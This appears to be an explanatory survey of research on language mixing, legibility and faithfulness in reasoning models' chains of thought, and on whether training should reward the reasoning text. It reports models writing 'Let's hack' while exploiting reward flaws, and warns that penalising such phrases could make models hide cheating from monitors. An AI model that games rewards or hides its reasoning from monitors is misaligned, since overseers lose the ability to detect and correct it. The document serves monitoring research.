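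Translating a finished chain of thought is also different from writing one. A translator can see the Chinese passage, while a model reasoning in English has to produce the English directly. If the Chinese word for a theorem helps the model recall a method it learned from Chinese textbooks, translating the word afterwards may do no harm, but the model might never have thought of the method without it. A model of fixed size may not have room to learn every method equally well in every language.

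Translated reasoning may also be longer, which can reduce accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the maximum length of R1-Zero's outputs as 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 tokens afterwards. When DeepSeek raised the limit, output length and accuracy both jumped. A mixed-language solution of 30,000 tokens would have fitted within the lower limit, but a translation 20% longer would have been cut off before reaching an answer. A length penalty would similarly put longer translations at a disadvantage even when they fit.

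*EfficientXLang* (2025) found that reasoning in other languages often used fewer tokens than reasoning in English, and that it stayed shorter after GPT-4o translated it into English. This suggests that the models reasoned differently in those languages, not just more compactly. It also supports the translation argument, since the shorter reasoning could be written in English even though the models didn't tend to write it that way.

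Finally, a translator has to understand the text. This is rarely a problem when a model alternates between ordinary English and Chinese, but nobody can reliably translate a string like the one from o3. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced the models' performance. If such passages help in ways that no reader can identify, there may be no readable version with the same content, and the translation argument gives no reason to expect that this kind of drift can be corrected without lowering reward.

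## Does reasoning in one language make a model easier to check?

Reasoning in the user's language is easier for that user to read. Developers may also want a monitor, meaning a person or another model that looks for errors and misconduct, to be able to follow the reasoning, and they may want the reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. A language-consistency reward counts words in the target language, so it directly affects only whether the user can read the text.

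The table shows four ways a model might reason about an English question.

| Reasoning | English words | User who reads only English | Monitor that reads English and Chinese | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear English that the model relies on | 100% | Can follow it | Can follow it | Yes |
| The same steps in English and Chinese | Below 100% | Misses parts | Can follow it | Yes |
| English words in senses peculiar to the model | 100% | Can't follow it | Probably can't follow it | Possibly |
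| Clear English written after the model has settled on an answer | 100% | Can follow it | Can follow it | No |

DeepSeek's reward would penalize only the mixture of English and Chinese, even though a bilingual monitor would learn more from that mixture than from the peculiar English or the after-the-fact explanation.

### Who has to be able to read it?

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores reasoning from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility measures whether someone with the user's language skills can follow the text, and coverage measures whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer. A mixture of languages scores 2 for legibility, and reasoning wholly in a language other than the prompt's scores 0. A Chinese solution to an English problem can still score 4 for coverage if a translation would show all the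 steps.

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose this strict standard because they assume that the first person to check a model's reasoning is the user who wrote the prompt. They expect other monitors, including capable models, to do at least as well.

They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade five reasoning models on hard tests. DeepSeek-R1 earned 99.2% of the points for legibility and 98.1% for coverage. It was the only model the grader found using a foreign language, and it occasionally switched to Chinese. If every legibility point R1 lost came from mixed-language responses that scored 2, those responses would make up only 1.6% of the total. However, the researchers graded only correct answers, and most of the test questions were in English. Li and colleagues also found that R1 seldom mixed languages on English questions.

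A capable model can usually follow a mixture of English and Chinese, but developers may not use their most capable model as a monitor. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, argue that researchers should also judge reasoning by how well weaker models can use it. They write that a weak monitor's performance increasingly depends on how legible the reasoning is. A small monitor might be unable to follow reasoning that switches languages. It might also understand English better than Swahili. If so, a reward for reasoning in Swahili would help a Swahili-speaking user but make monitoring harder.

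### When the words are English but the meaning is unclear

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* gives a mild example of odd English in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge. Users have built "Claudish-to-English" translators for such text, but a monitor could probably work out the meaning without one.

While evaluating GPT-5, the research organisation METR found a passage of the model's reasoning that is much harder to understand. It includes the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by an announcement of the final steps for some code. Both phrases are in English, so knowing another language wouldn't help a reader.

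It is harder to establish how often this happens and whether the strange text helps the model. The best-known study is *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025). In its test, R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without the usual answer choices. GPT-4o then scored how illegible the reasoning was. R1 averaged 4.30, and 29.4% of its responses scored 7 or more.

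*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a later research note by the writer nostalgebraist, casts doubt on these figures. Jose had used a copy of R1 hosted by the company Targon. When nostalgebraist ran the same code with a copy hosted by Novita, the average score fell to about 2.3 and no response scored above 5. The model also did better on the questions.

| R1 hosted by | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
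|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.3 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (the re-run) | 2.3 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

The gap was widest on questions where the original responses had an average illegibility score of at least 7. Targon's copy got 78% of these wrong and Novita's 48%. The most likely explanation is that something in Targon's setup had damaged the model, and that much of the gibberish therefore did not come from DeepSeek's training. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, which would have been the natural baseline.

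Jose replied that the re-run was "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper does not support some of its conclusions. Jose also mentioned feedback that the grader had given inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Another researcher had trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and their post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes limits to using a model as the judge. A judge may mark down Chinese words that make sense in context, and so count language mixing as illegibility.

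The earlier finding that models did worse without their illegible passages also comes from Jose's paper. It suggests that the models were using the text, but they may also have done worse because deleting part of a chain of thought leaves a model to continue from something it would not have written.

Legible text might be better than illegible text, even if illegible text is better than nothing. To test this, Jose sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and compared their legibility with their correctness. Overall, the two had very little correlation, though on many individual questions the more legible responses were correct more often or less often. Jose believes these results are still of some interest despite the hosting problem. This comparison matters more than the deletion test to a developer considering a legibility reward, because the reward would replace illegible reasoning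 with other reasoning rather than just remove it.

### Is reasoning more faithful in some languages?

Zhao and colleagues tested faithfulness by planting false numbers in the last sentence of models' reasoning and, in a separate test, by removing a third of the reasoning. They counted a changed answer as a sign that the model had been using the text. Both tests used 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages. To keep the model in the question's language, they began each chain of thought with a phrase in that language.

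The table shows how often the answer matched the false number. The first five models are ones that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output.

| Model | English | French | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 56% | 46% | 71% | 59% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 26% | 54% | 54% | 62% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 12% | 46% | 59% | 61% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 52% | 42% | 63% | 44% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 24% | 34% | 7% | 56% |
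| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2% | 6% | 2% | 3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models depend more on their written reasoning when it is in a language other than English. The results for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models fit this conclusion well. But the two smallest models in the table followed the false number more often in English than in French, and the largest Llama model followed it least in Chinese.

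The two kinds of damage can also give opposite results. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, the false number lowered accuracy by 16 points in English and 64 in Chinese. Removing the last third of the reasoning lowered it by 26 points in English and 14 in Chinese. The model therefore seems to depend more on its Chinese reasoning in the first test and on its English reasoning in the second.

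Copying a false number isn't clearly a sign of faithfulness, either. If the earlier steps are correct, a model that ignores one wrong number at the end may be using its reasoning more carefully than one that repeats it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 models rarely copied the false numbers because they had seen the problems during training. But a model that had memorised the answers should also get them right when part of its reasoning is removed, and removing the last third of the reasoning lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy in English by 76 points.

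Differences in ability may explain some of the variation between languages. A model that can solve a problem in English without writing anything down depends less on its written reasoning than one struggling in Thai. Consistent with this, larger models depended less on the last part of their reasoning. But Zhao and colleagues report that the differences also appear on translated AIME problems, which are much harder, so easy questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

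In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) measured faithfulness without altering the text. They translated 313 mathematics problems into French and Greek, along with 1,102 versions made unsolvable by missing or contradictory information. A probe predicted from each model's internal activity whether the problem was solvable, and another model judged whether the written reasoning presented it as solvable. The reasoning counted as faithful when the two agreed.

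For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they agreed 71.2% of the time in English, 73.0% in French and 72.3% in Greek. Gemma 4 and a smaller Qwen3 model were also slightly less faithful in English, but Llama 3.1, which is less multilingual, was most faithful in English.

The wording of the prompt mattered far more. When the researchers told Gemma that it could declare a problem unsolvable, agreement on the unsolvable English problems rose from 27.1% to 76.2%. Some of the disagreements may also be the probe's errors, since it was trained on whether problems were solvable, not on direct evidence of what the model believed. Neither this study nor Zhao and colleagues' gives developers much reason to choose a language to improve faithfulness.

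### Should training reward the reasoning text?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why legible reasoning is worth protecting. While a language model computes one token, information passes only forward through its layers. To carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write a token and read it. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which the model uses as working memory.

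This guarantees that some of the reasoning on a hard task is in the text, but not that anyone can understand it. People usually can, because pretraining on human writing teaches models to use words much as people do. Korbak and colleagues warn that this might change if developers greatly expand outcome-based reinforcement learning, which does not reward legibility. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also calls this view into a model's reasoning fragile in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

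One response would be to reward legible reasoning directly, but Korbak and colleagues also give the main argument against putting any reward on the reasoning text. When only the answer is rewarded, there is no pressure on a model to make its reasoning look good, so the reasoning can reveal things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to cheat. Models caught exploiting a flaw in their reward have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. If training penalised such phrases, a model might stop writing them but continue to cheat, and a monitor reading the reasoning would lose that warning sign.

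Even so, Korbak and colleagues don't rule out supervising the reasoning, because it might also make models reason more safely. They would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider returning to an earlier version of a model if monitorability declines during training.

Their warning covers rewards for length and style as well as content, so it applies to a language-consistency reward. But this reward is unusual in giving a model no incentive to hide its plan, because "Let's hack" earns the same consistency score as any other English sentence. A model could still earn the reward with filler or almost no reasoning, and one that reasons badly in the target language might learn to do more of its reasoning internally. Researchers could check for this by running Zhao and colleagues'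 tests on two copies of a model, one trained with the reward and one without.

The conversational style of R1's reasoning is a clearer case of text made to appeal to readers. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that it asked for short paragraphs, a natural and engaging tone, and no technical formatting. One of its training examples begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and soon continues "Hmm, okay, let me break this down."

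DeepSeek designed the style of reasoning that includes words like "Hmm", and has warned that it may lead users to trust the model too much. A reader might take "Hmm" as a sign that the model has paused over a difficulty. The style makes the reasoning more pleasant to read, but not a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek introduced it through fine-tuning examples, not a reward, so protecting the reasoning only from rewards wouldn't prevent this problem.

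Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reply that developers should train models to be easier to monitor. Their method rewards chains of thought that are informative about what the model then does. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own chain of thought than after others the model wrote for the same question. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular one. The method also discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given text, because it could otherwise score well by giving ordinary words private meanings.

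Anwar and colleagues tested this on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less useful to monitors, and recovered most or all of the loss. The method also improved models without such damage, and the gains came with more faithful reasoning. Training pressure on the text can therefore make it more truthful if the reward depends on how the reasoning relates to the output, but a language-consistency reward does not depend on that relation. Anwar and colleagues' reward uses the model's own probabilities, so an informative passage in Chinese can score as high as one in English. A developer who wanted users to be able to read the reasoning would still need another way to control its language.
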